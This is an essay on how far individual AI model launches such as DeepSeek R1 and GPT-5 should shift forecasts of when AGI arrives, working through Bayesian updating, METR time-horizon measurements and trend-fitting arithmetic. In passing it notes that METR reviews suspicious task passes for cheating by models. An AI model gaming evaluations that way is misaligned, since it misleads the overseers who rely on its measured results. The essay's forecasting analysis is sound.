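# How Much a Single AI Model Launch Should Change Beliefs About When AGI Arrives

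## AGI timelines and the two swings of opinion in 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An AGI timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when such AI will arrive. In 2025, two model launches moved opinion about AI in opposite directions. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and many investors, commentators and politicians took it as proof that China had caught up with the United States. In August, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5, and many people took it as proof that AI progress had stalled. Both views reached officials in Washington, who were deciding which advanced chips American firms could sell abroad and how seriously to take AGI. The launches raised the question of how far one launch should move a timeline, and whether these two moved American policymakers' timelines too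 far.

Forecasters do not agree on what would count as AGI. Goldman (2025) recounts in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can do essentially any industrial or military work that otherwise needs human intelligence. The researchers who popularised it in the early 2000s meant a system that could learn to do any cognitive task a competent person can. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and some researchers require it to match the best human expert in every field. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" therefore means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

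### A spread of probabilities

Even with a fixed threshold for AGI, a forecast spreads its probability over many years, as the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026). One of his examples was Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast is early by expert standards, and it is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the single most likely year but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. He thinks it is as likely as not to arrive by 2030, his median. His 80% interval, with a 10% chance of arrival falling outside it at each end, runs from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an interval from three to a hundred years away, but it uses a different threshold: AI that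 could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology.

Most of this is lost when a forecaster names a single year. Ord expects almost anyone who hears "four years" from Kokotajlo to understand "between three and five", and to dismiss him if AGI has not arrived by then.

Governments have a particular reason to consider the full range of possible dates. Kokotajlo's forecast puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. The value of a policy can also depend on the date. Ord gives the example of export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. If transformative AI does not come until 2035, China will have had thirteen years of extra incentive to build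 its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead. According to Ord, the White House considered this effect when it drafted the rules, but it focused on shorter timelines.

Officials also cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear, since Ord thinks it will probably last until the events arrive. He warns ministers against picking whichever credible date they prefer, comparing those who do to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

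### Terms for measuring progress

The frontier is the best capability available from any developer on a given date. A new, cheap and popular model can still be well behind it.

A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI (2024) introduced the first well-known example, o1-preview. The companion post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), attributes this ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to good results.

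A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The measure describes how difficult a task a model can complete, and METR warns against reading it as how long a model can run unattended.

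The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each model from 41 benchmarks, or standardised tests. A single benchmark stops being useful once models score near the top of it, but combining many lets Epoch compare models released years apart.

### The chronology

The swings of 2025 began with reasoning models in late 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September and showed its successor, o3, in December. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, and that a version using 172 times as much computing scored 87.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% that same year. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, concluded that people would have to revise all their intuitions about what AI could do (quoted in Willison, 20 December 2024).

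On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a reasoning model that it called "on par with OpenAI-o1" and that anyone could download, modify and sell. Within a week, much of the press and many investors had concluded that China had caught up or nearly caught up. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a single-day record, and President Trump told American industry to treat the model as a "wakeup call", according to GZERO Media's *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war*. Fortune (2025) wrote the next day that DeepSeek's success was undermining the perceived dominance of US firms.

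OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April, in a version that differed from the one ARC Prize had tested. By then many people in the industry had concluded that AGI was a few years off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in January that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, had said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In April Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said AGI was three to five years away. The scenario *AI 2027* reached a very large audience in the same months. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours later pointed out that its writers expected a superhuman AI programmer about a year and a half later than the scenario had it.

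OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and gave free ChatGPT users limited access. Many commentators concluded that AI had plateaued. They had been primed to look for a plateau. On launch day, Hürriyet Daily News' *GPT-5 arrives* presented the release as a gauge of whether generative AI was still advancing rapidly. The forecaster Peter Wildeford mocked the habit of reading launches this way in *GPT-5*, comparing each model release to Groundhog Day, with pundits announcing whether there would be six more weeks of AI winter. By 25 August Goldman was reporting that AGI talk had gone out of fashion in Silicon Valley. Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term", and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had called it "overhyped".

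Specialists were also growing more cautious in the same months, for reasons that had little to do with GPT-5. 80,000 Hours attributes this to what they learned about reasoning models. Training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, had not produced models that could book a flight or organise an event. Much of the gain had also come from letting models compute for longer on each question, which is expensive and hard to repeat on the same scale. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast for a strong form of AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. This delay of a little over two years is a much milder change than concluding that progress had stopped, a view 80,000 Hours found mainly among journalists and academics.

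Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Over the following weeks, programmers who used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out a job over many steps) could now finish substantial projects alone. On 4 January 2026 Willison described the change as small improvements that had moved models across an invisible line, beyond which they could solve many harder coding problems. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had spent that winter preparing an explanation of why timelines had lengthened, and had to add an update in February 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he calls Opus 4.5 the key breakthrough and cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who dismissed agents as "slop" in October and said two months later that he had never felt so far behind. Yet Wiblin could see no progress on the obstacles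 that sceptics had named, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job. In the February update, he judged that the mood had probably swung too far towards long timelines and was probably now swinging too far towards short ones.

### Five questions a launch can bear on

People drew conclusions from these launches about when AGI will arrive, how fast AI is progressing, who leads, what a given capability costs, and how widely it spreads. These are separate questions, and a launch can be strong evidence on one and almost no evidence on another.

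R1 was mainly news about cost and who leads in AI. A country can catch up to the frontier without advancing it, so a good Chinese model need not bring AGI any closer. Any effect on timelines would have to be indirect, for instance if cheaper training let more developers compete or if American firms responded by spending more.

AI progress also includes lower costs. 80,000 Hours reports that in late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 of computing per question to reach its high score on ARC-AGI-1, and a year later it matched that performance for $11. The best score did not rise, but the change was enormous for a business deciding whether to use the technology. GPT-5 was partly this kind of progress. Altman said that OpenAI was short of chips, so it chose to make a capable model that was cheap to run, though it could have built another giant one.

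How widely a model spreads depends on its price, its license and whether ordinary users find it worth the trouble. Altman claimed 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, so the launch put a newer model in front of an audience that few other products could reach. DeepSeek gave R1 away. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) suggested that China could soon be selling what the rest of the world wanted, "good enough" technology at an affordable price. Wide adoption is easily mistaken for fast progress. In its February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that this happened with Opus 4.5, that models improved steadily until they were useful enough for workplaces to adopt in large numbers, and that the burst of adoption then felt like an acceleration.

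Judging how fast progress is requires at least two models, their release dates and a fair comparison between them. GPT-5 looks like a small step from o3 but a very large one from the original GPT-4, so people came to opposite views of the same launch.

The arrival date of AGI is the hardest of the five to infer from a launch. It depends on the speed of progress, how far there is to go, whether present methods will get there, and which threshold the forecaster has in mind. Evidence of fast progress may not change a timeline. When Wiblin reviewed his own forecast in July 2026, he was impressed that time horizons had kept doubling every four months, but this didn't change his mind because he had already expected it.

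Overreacting means changing a belief more than the evidence justifies, so a charge of overreaction depends on which belief changed. After R1 it was mostly people's beliefs about China's position that changed, and after GPT-5 it was their beliefs about the speed of progress and the date of AGI. Someone could have overreacted to one launch and judged the other correctly.

### The argument that policymakers overreacted

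The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made an early and forceful version of the argument in his August 2025 post *GPT-5*. He called the model's reception a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment" because he thought the forces that had led people to overrate R1 were now leading them to underrate OpenAI. He feared that Washington would stop planning for AGI, and he wanted it to keep its export controls on China. The full argument has four premises, all of them necessary.

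1. Both launches fell near existing trends. METR (2026) reports that the models it measured over 2025 improved at a rate consistent with the historical trend, and Wiblin places GPT-5 squarely on the trend in capabilities. Mowshowitz considers R1 a good but ordinary model, substantially behind the frontier. For R1 the relevant trend also includes the distance between Chinese and American models, since that was what people thought had changed.

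2. Those trends are a better guide to AGI than impressions of a launch. Ord takes this side in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Wiblin that lists trust in a model's surface impressiveness among the common errors. The difficulty is that the trends have blind spots. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks that are mostly software work with clear criteria for success, and acknowledges that most jobs are messier. A disappointed user may have noticed something that the tests leave out.

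3. Officials' beliefs moved further than the evidence allowed. To establish this, a critic has to know what officials believed before and after each launch, and how large a change the launch warranted. Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, on how many people in Washington were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed, some of whom barely used AI. That is testimony about the talk of the city, and an official's private forecast may be another matter.

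4. The launches caused the movement. Mowshowitz himself has doubts here. He notes that the administration had made its chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, and had begun to describe the AI race in terms of market share, before GPT-5 came out. If officials already held a view and seized on the launch because it suited them, then they were engaged in motivated updating, which is a different fault from overreaction and calls for a different remedy.

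The evidence on each premise follows, starting with how far a single result should move a forecast.

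## How far one new result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare two hypotheses. A forecaster who thinks AI progress is twice as likely to be steady as to have stalled holds odds of 2 to 1. When a new result comes in, she works out how probable that result was under each hypothesis and divides one probability by the other. The quotient is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is:

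new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a steady trend would produce a given score 60% of the time and a stalled one 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a forecaster who gave a steady trend odds of 2 to 1 should raise them to 6 to 1 after seeing that score. If these are the only two possibilities, her probability of a steady trend rises from 67% to 86%.

A result that every hypothesis predicted equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds between them. In August 2025 almost everyone who followed AI expected GPT-5 to do somewhat better than o3, whether they thought AGI would come in 2028 or in 2050. When it did, neither group had a reason to change its forecast. A result can shift a forecast only where the hypotheses' predictions differ, and for a new model that is usually in the size of the improvement. This is why Wiblin could be impressed by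 the doublings of 2026 and still not change his forecast.

The rule also requires that if a strong launch would shorten a forecaster's timeline, a weak one would lengthen it. Before the launch, her possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, must sum to zero. She breaks the rule if she would read a strong GPT-5 as a sign that AGI is near but dismiss a weak one as a hiccup, or if she would dismiss a strong one as hype but read a weak one as a plateau. The easiest way to avoid this is to write down before the launch what each hypothesis predicts.

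### What GPT-5's miss was worth in months

In the weeks before GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a median forecast of 2.75 hours for its time horizon. He started from o3's horizon of about 1.5 hours and assumed it would double every four months, the rate METR had found for 2024 and 2025. The two launches were about four months apart, which gave him three hours. He then subtracted 15 minutes because early reports about GPT-5 were lukewarm, Claude Opus 4 had done worse than he expected, and he suspected that METR's tests understated long horizons.

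METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025), a LessWrong thread, compares this with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, the previous record-holder. GPT-5 set a new record but fell short of Greenblatt's forecast.

Doublings are the natural unit for the shortfall, because a time horizon that grows exponentially takes the same time over each one. The ratio of 165 minutes to 137 is 1.20, which is 0.27 of a doubling. A model that is d doublings short stands where the trend should have been d doubling times earlier. If growth then continues at the old rate, it reaches every later milestone late by the same amount:

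delay = d × doubling time

GPT-5's miss of 0.27 of a doubling is a delay of about one month if the doubling time is four months, and about two months if it is seven. The delay is the same whether the milestone is a horizon of a day, a month or a year. The median forecast on Metaculus moved 28 months later over roughly the year that included this launch, so GPT-5's miss could account for very little of the change.

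Even a delay of one or two months is probably too much, because it assumes that measurement error caused none of the shortfall. METR gave GPT-5 a 95% interval of 68 to 281 minutes, a range of about two doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve on the doubling scale, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.52 of a doubling, nearly twice the shortfall. If a forecaster's uncertainty about GPT-5's true horizon was about as large as this standard error, she should move only halfway from her forecast to the measurement, which halves the delay.

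The shortfall also depended on how METR scored the test. One participant in tdko's thread pointed out that GPT-5 could have reached 161 minutes without what he called spurious failures. That would leave a gap of 0.04 of a doubling, worth about four days. In January 2026, five months after the launch, METR published new estimates from a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5 rose to 214 minutes while o3 rose to 121. Greenblatt had expected GPT-5's horizon to be about 1.8 times o3's, which on the new tasks means 217 minutes, so the miss nearly disappeared even though the model had not changed.

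Whether GPT-5 fell short depends on the trend a person expected. A seven-month doubling time starting from o3 gives a time horizon of 133 minutes for 7 August, and GPT-5's was slightly longer.

### What one model does to a fitted trend

A new model can also change the estimated speed of progress. This could affect a forecast much more, because an error in speed accumulates over every doubling still to come. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fits the trend by ordinary least squares. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and draws the straight line that minimizes the sum of squared errors. The slope of the line is the rate of progress in doublings per day.

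When a forecaster adds one model to such a fit, the slope changes by

e × (x − mean x) / S

Here e is the new model's miss against the old line, in doublings, and x is its release date. The mean of x and S, the sum of squared deviations from that mean, both include the new model. The older models' misses drop out of the formula because they already balance around the old line. The new model therefore has a large effect if it misses by a lot and its date is far from the average, and a small effect if the existing dates are many or widely spread.

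The table shows the models through GPT-5 that set a record at release in METR's comparison of its old and new estimates. The horizons are METR's original estimates, and the dates come from the course page *AI Doubling Rate*.

| Model | Release date | Days since GPT-4 | Horizon (minutes) | Horizon in doublings above one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 237 | 8.5 | 3.09 |
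| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 56 | 5.81 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 94 | 6.55 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 848 | 109 | 6.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 875 | 114 | 6.83 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 138 | 7.11 |

A line fitted to the first six models has a doubling time of 186 days and predicts a time horizon of 118 minutes on GPT-5's release date. GPT-5 reached 138 minutes, which is 0.23 doublings above the line, so e is +0.23. It was released 261 days after the average release date of all seven models, and S, the sum of the squared differences between each release date and that average, is about 743,000. Adding GPT-5 therefore raises the slope by 0.23 × 261 / 743,000, or 0.00008 doublings a day, from 0.00537 to 0.00545. The doubling time falls from 186 days to 184.

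On this longer view, GPT-5 did slightly better than expected, and the new slope shortens each doubling by almost three days. GPT-5 was 6.2 doublings short of a horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, so the forecast for that milestone moves about two and a half weeks earlier.

Very surprising results would also have changed this line little. If GPT-5 had only matched o3, the doubling time would have risen from 186 days to 190. If GPT-5 had reached six hours, the doubling time would have fallen to 169 days.

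One new model moves a forecast much more when the trend is fitted to a shorter window. A line through only the four earlier models from 2025 has a doubling time of 175 days, and adding GPT-5 shortens it to 160. Over 6.2 doublings, that moves the forecast by about three months, compared with a few weeks for the longer line. The short window would show a real change of pace sooner, but it would also be more affected by noise. The faster trend that Greenblatt used has the same weakness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports low confidence in that trend because only seven frontier models fell within 2024 and 2025, and *METR Time Horizons*, a later forum post, gives six as the number of data points behind the early estimate.

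Measurement noise affects the slope less than it affects any single model's horizon. If METR's sample of tasks happens to be easy for AI systems, it is easy for all of them, so every model's horizon comes out too high and the line moves up without tilting much. METR is therefore more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon.

Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others, though this arithmetic treats them as equal. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated how hard each task was for the systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30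 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Both GPT-4 models in the table have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, while o3 and GPT-5 have longer ones. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is therefore a fairer measure of progress than the gain since GPT-4, and a trend line that starts at GPT-4 probably overstates how fast ability was growing in its early part.

### Three hypotheses about the pace

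A fitted line assumes that progress has one constant rate, but the dispute in August 2025 was over whether the rate had changed. Bayes' rule can address that question. The example below uses simple assumptions and invented starting probabilities.

A forecaster might consider three hypotheses about the pace of AI progress at GPT-5's launch. Under "stall", which she gives 25%, models have stopped improving and GPT-5's true horizon equals o3's, 92 minutes. Under "steady", which she gives 50%, it equals Greenblatt's forecast of 165 minutes. Under "fast", which she gives 25%, it is 360 minutes, the threshold Greenblatt had set in advance for a large update. She assumes that METR's errors, measured in doublings of the horizon, follow a bell curve with a standard error of 0.52.

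METR's 137 minutes is 0.57 of a doubling, or 1.1 standard errors, above the "stall" figure. The height of a bell curve at that distance is 0.54 of its peak. The same calculation gives 0.88 for "steady" and 0.03 for "fast". She multiplies each height by the matching starting probability and rescales the products to add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | GPT-5's true horizon | Starting probability | Fit to 137 minutes | Probability after the launch | With METR's 2026 figures |
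|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 92 minutes | 25% | 0.54 | 23% | 12% |
| Steady | 165 minutes | 50% | 0.88 | 75% | 84% |
| Fast | 360 minutes | 25% | 0.03 | 1% | 4% |

The last column uses the 2026 horizons for o3 and GPT-5, 121 and 214 minutes, and keeps the same ratios between the hypotheses, so "steady" becomes 217 minutes and "fast" about 473. One column sums to 99% because of rounding.

The GPT-5 result was about 32 times as likely under "steady" as under "fast", which nearly ruled out "fast". A forecaster who had relied on a sudden acceleration should have changed her mind a good deal. The result was only 1.6 times as likely under "steady" as under "stall", so it was weak evidence against a stall. A commentator who raised the probability of a stall from 25% to 80% after this launch treated the result as 12 times as likely under a stall as under the alternatives. Even if METR had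 measured GPT-5 at exactly o3's 92 minutes, the probability of a stall would have risen only to 65%.

These conclusions hold up under some changes to the assumptions. A sceptic who started with 50% on "stall", 40% on "steady" and 10% on "fast" would end with about 43% on "stall". The standard error of 0.52 is probably too large, because the errors for o3 and GPT-5 are partly correlated and the gap between the two models is known more precisely than either figure. With an error of 0.3, "stall" falls from 25% to 11%. Allowing for the vagueness of each hypothesis would have the opposite effect, since nobody who believes in steady progress expects exactly 165 minutes.

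The choice of hypotheses matters more. A return to the seven-month doubling time, which predicts 133 minutes for GPT-5, fits the result slightly better than Greenblatt's forecast does, by a ratio of 1.1. GPT-5 was therefore almost no help in choosing between a four-month and a seven-month pace, although the 6.2 doublings from GPT-5 to a one-month horizon take about two years at the four-month pace and three and a half at the seven-month pace. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 doesn't settle the question either, because the growth between them implies a doubling time of about 204 days on METR's old tasks and 137 on the new ones.

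The effect on an AGI forecast depends on the date being forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 40% if progress is fast, 10% if it is steady and zero if it has stalled, and GPT-5's launch lowers her overall chance from 15% to 8%. If her chances of AGI by 2040 in the same three cases are 90%, 80% and 50%, her overall chance for that date falls only from 75% to 73%. These numbers are invented, but in general, evidence against a sudden acceleration lowers the chance of AGI in the next few years and barely changes the chance by later dates. One launch can therefore justify halving the chance of AGI within two years without justifying the conclusion that AGI is decades away. It is also uncertain how METR's software tasks relate to AGI, which weakens the effect on both dates.

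### One surprise and two in a row

A first disappointing model might be the earliest sign that a trend has broken. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well people judge such signs. Participants watched balls being drawn from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, there was a small chance of a permanent switch to an urn of mostly blue balls. A blue ball could therefore mean that the switch had happened, or it could have come from the first urn by chance. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the contents of the urns, so the researchers could compare their judgements with the exact answer from Bayes' rule.

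Suppose balls are drawn from one urn, with a 5% chance before each draw of a switch to a second urn, where a blue ball is three times as likely. If the first ball is blue, the probability that the switch has happened rises to 14%. A second blue ball in a row raises it to 40%, and a third to 69%. If the second ball is red instead, the probability falls back to 7%. Two surprises in a row raise the probability by much more than twice as much as one, because each multiplies the odds and the second multiplies odds that the first has already raised.

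When evidence is noisier and switches are rarer, even two blue balls count for little. In the most stable and noisiest setting of Massey and Wu's first experiment, there was a 2% chance of a switch before each draw, and a blue ball was only 1.5 times as likely after a switch as before it. The exact probability that a switch has happened is 3% after one blue ball and 7% after two.

People did not adjust enough for the difference between such settings. In the first experiment, 40 participants reported a probability after each draw. When switches were common and the evidence clear, a blue ball should typically have raised their probability by 23 percentage points, but they raised it by 12. When switches were rare and the evidence weak, they should have raised it by 6 points, but they raised it by 2. They reacted too little in 11 of the 12 settings, so the study does not show that people always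 overreact. Massey and Wu found that people attend to the striking signal and neglect how reliable its source is, a pattern they call system neglect. As a result, people lean towards overreaction, relative to other settings, where the trend is stable and the evidence noisy. A second experiment, with 32 participants, gave the same pattern when the researchers matched the sequences so that the correct probability was nearly identical in every setting.

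In a third experiment, the 50 participants only had to predict the colour of the next ball, and they did overreact, changing their predictions 42% more often than Bayes' rule warranted. When they first bet on a switch, its true probability averaged 11% in the stable, noisy setting and 90% in the unstable, clear one. Massey and Wu suggest that a choice between two options leaves no room for a small adjustment. Commentators who have to declare whether AI has plateaued face the same kind of choice, but a forecaster who reports a probability can adjust it slightly.

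*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a more recent study with the same kind of task, also found that people overestimate the chance of a change when it is low and the strength of evidence when it is weak. AI launches look like the stable and noisy case. The time-horizon trend had held for six years by 2025, and a single measurement carried an error of half a doubling. The comparison is limited, though, because forecasters don't know the true chance that a trend in AI will break before the next model. Someone with good reason to expect a break, such as a coming shortage of chips or data, should react more strongly to the first sign of one.

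Massey and Wu trace the habit to earlier work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on the strength and the weight of evidence. If a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, 32 heads in 60 throws is more than twice as strong a sign of the 70% coin as four heads in five. Only the surplus of heads over tails matters, and it is four in the long run and three in the short one. Yet the short run looks more convincing. A launch is vivid like the short run, while a slow trend across many models is more like the long one.

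The models released after GPT-5 show how misleading a run of surprises can be. In September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1 hour 53 minutes, below GPT-5. One participant in tdko's thread concluded that the faster growth some people had expected had not held up, though he added that this was only one data point. In November METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and described it as on trend. The result was almost a full doubling below what a four-month doubling time from o3 predicted. A forecaster who expected the four-month trend and followed only OpenAI's models had now seen two shortfalls in a row, the second larger than the first.

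Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which METR put at 289 minutes, less than 0.2 of a doubling below the same four-month doubling trend. The weaker models released in between were poor evidence that the frontier had stopped advancing. METR's tests may also have made several models look worse in the same way. In that case, a second shortfall would repeat much of the evidence from the first, and the odds should not be updated in full for both. Two shortfalls from different developers on different tests would be far stronger evidence than two from one company on one test.

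### When one launch deserves a large update

Before the launch, Greenblatt had also described the result that would have changed his mind. If GPT-5 had a horizon of more than six hours, two doublings beyond o3, he would conclude that software ability was growing fast in 2025 and would expect that growth to continue. He meant performance equivalent to six hours across several measures, including METR's. He also planned to reassess two to six weeks after the release, once people knew the model better.

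Deciding before a launch what scores would count as surprising prevents a forecaster from choosing the threshold to suit the result. A new model comes with scores on dozens of tests. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a startling result when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one is 64%. A forecaster who picks out scores afterwards can usually find a reason to be either amazed or disappointed.

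Agreement between several measures is stronger evidence than a single result, because each measure has its own flaws. Developers can train a model for one kind of test, and a test can contain faulty tasks. When measures with unrelated flaws agree, their likelihood ratios multiply.

Whether a jump is evidence about later models depends on its cause. Greenblatt thought GPT-5 was more likely to show a jump if OpenAI had focused on software when training it but not when training o3. Such a gain would come largely from catching up on neglected work, which a company can do only once. A method that improves with more computing can keep producing gains for as long as developers can afford to scale it. In 2025 reinforcement learning still used a small share of training compute, so developers had room to expand it. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning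 takes up a sizable share of the spending.

Of the launches that preceded GPT-5, o3 came closest to meeting all three conditions. METR had published its trend a month before OpenAI released o3 to the public, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that o3 landed above that trend by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.006). The model had also made a large jump on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a very different test, and it relied on reinforcement learning. In the forum thread *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4 mini*, one participant noted that o3 had a horizon of an hour and a half, up from 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than two months earlier. If horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months, as they had over the past year, he expected them to reach 16 hours in another 12 months. He guessed that realistic work would keep to the slower seven-month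 pace, so his large update applied only to tasks that a computer can score. In May 2026, about 13 months after o3's release, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

A launch can rarely justify as large an update towards slower progress as towards faster progress. Greenblatt pointed out that a shortfall is harder to recognise than a leap far above the trend. A new model is almost always somewhat better than the last, and the difference between a two-hour time horizon and a three-hour one is hard to measure. Evidence of a plateau has to build up over several releases from several developers, so no one could have had it within days of GPT-5's launch.

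## What the task-horizon and benchmark trends measure, and how firmly they point to AGI

A launch is surprising only relative to a trend, and in 2025 and 2026 forecasters mostly used two: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The methodological choices behind these trends can shift an AGI forecast by years, while GPT-5's shortfall justified a shift of only a month or two.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

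METR starts with a collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper that introduced the measure, used 170. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, each take a person less than a minute. Most of the others are problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take between one minute and about 30 hours. A typical one, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script that does it. METR has since expanded the collection to 228 tasks.

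METR then pays contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish the tasks as fast as they can. It gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. The contractors are new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on some of METR's own programming work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer two hours, and someone who already knows the code might finish them in a few minutes.

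METR then runs the model six to eight times on each task, using a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. A computer marks each attempt pass or fail, and people review suspicious passes for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. For each model, METR finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

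Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%. These figures imply a slope, β, of about 0.67. On the same curve, the model would succeed at 84% of one-hour tasks and 31% of 40-hour tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon can therefore fail at some short tasks while completing some very long ones.

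The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How much a single measurement can move

On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5's time horizon is 214 minutes, with a 95% interval of 117 to 480 minutes, still about two doublings wide. METR gets the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the collection. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and METR thinks the choice of tasks alone can often put a horizon off by a factor of two in either direction.

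The task-horizon evidence is weakest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. When it compared such estimates with real timings, 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the measured time.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how this affects a model near the top of the range. METR's standard analysis gave it a horizon of 12 hours. In the March 2026 study that sets out the formula, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. This could only raise the model's success rate, yet its horizon fell to nine hours. The model had failed a few trivial tasks, and fitting those failures had flattened the curve and extended it towards longer tasks.

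METR also calculated the horizon without the 34 tasks whose content is public. It fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, so it saw the drop as an example of how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. The drop is 0.74 of a doubling, nearly three times the amount by which GPT-5 missed Greenblatt's forecast.

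METR was more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon, and that judgment has since held up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

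An error that grows with task length could still change the estimated doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

### The suite runs out of long tasks

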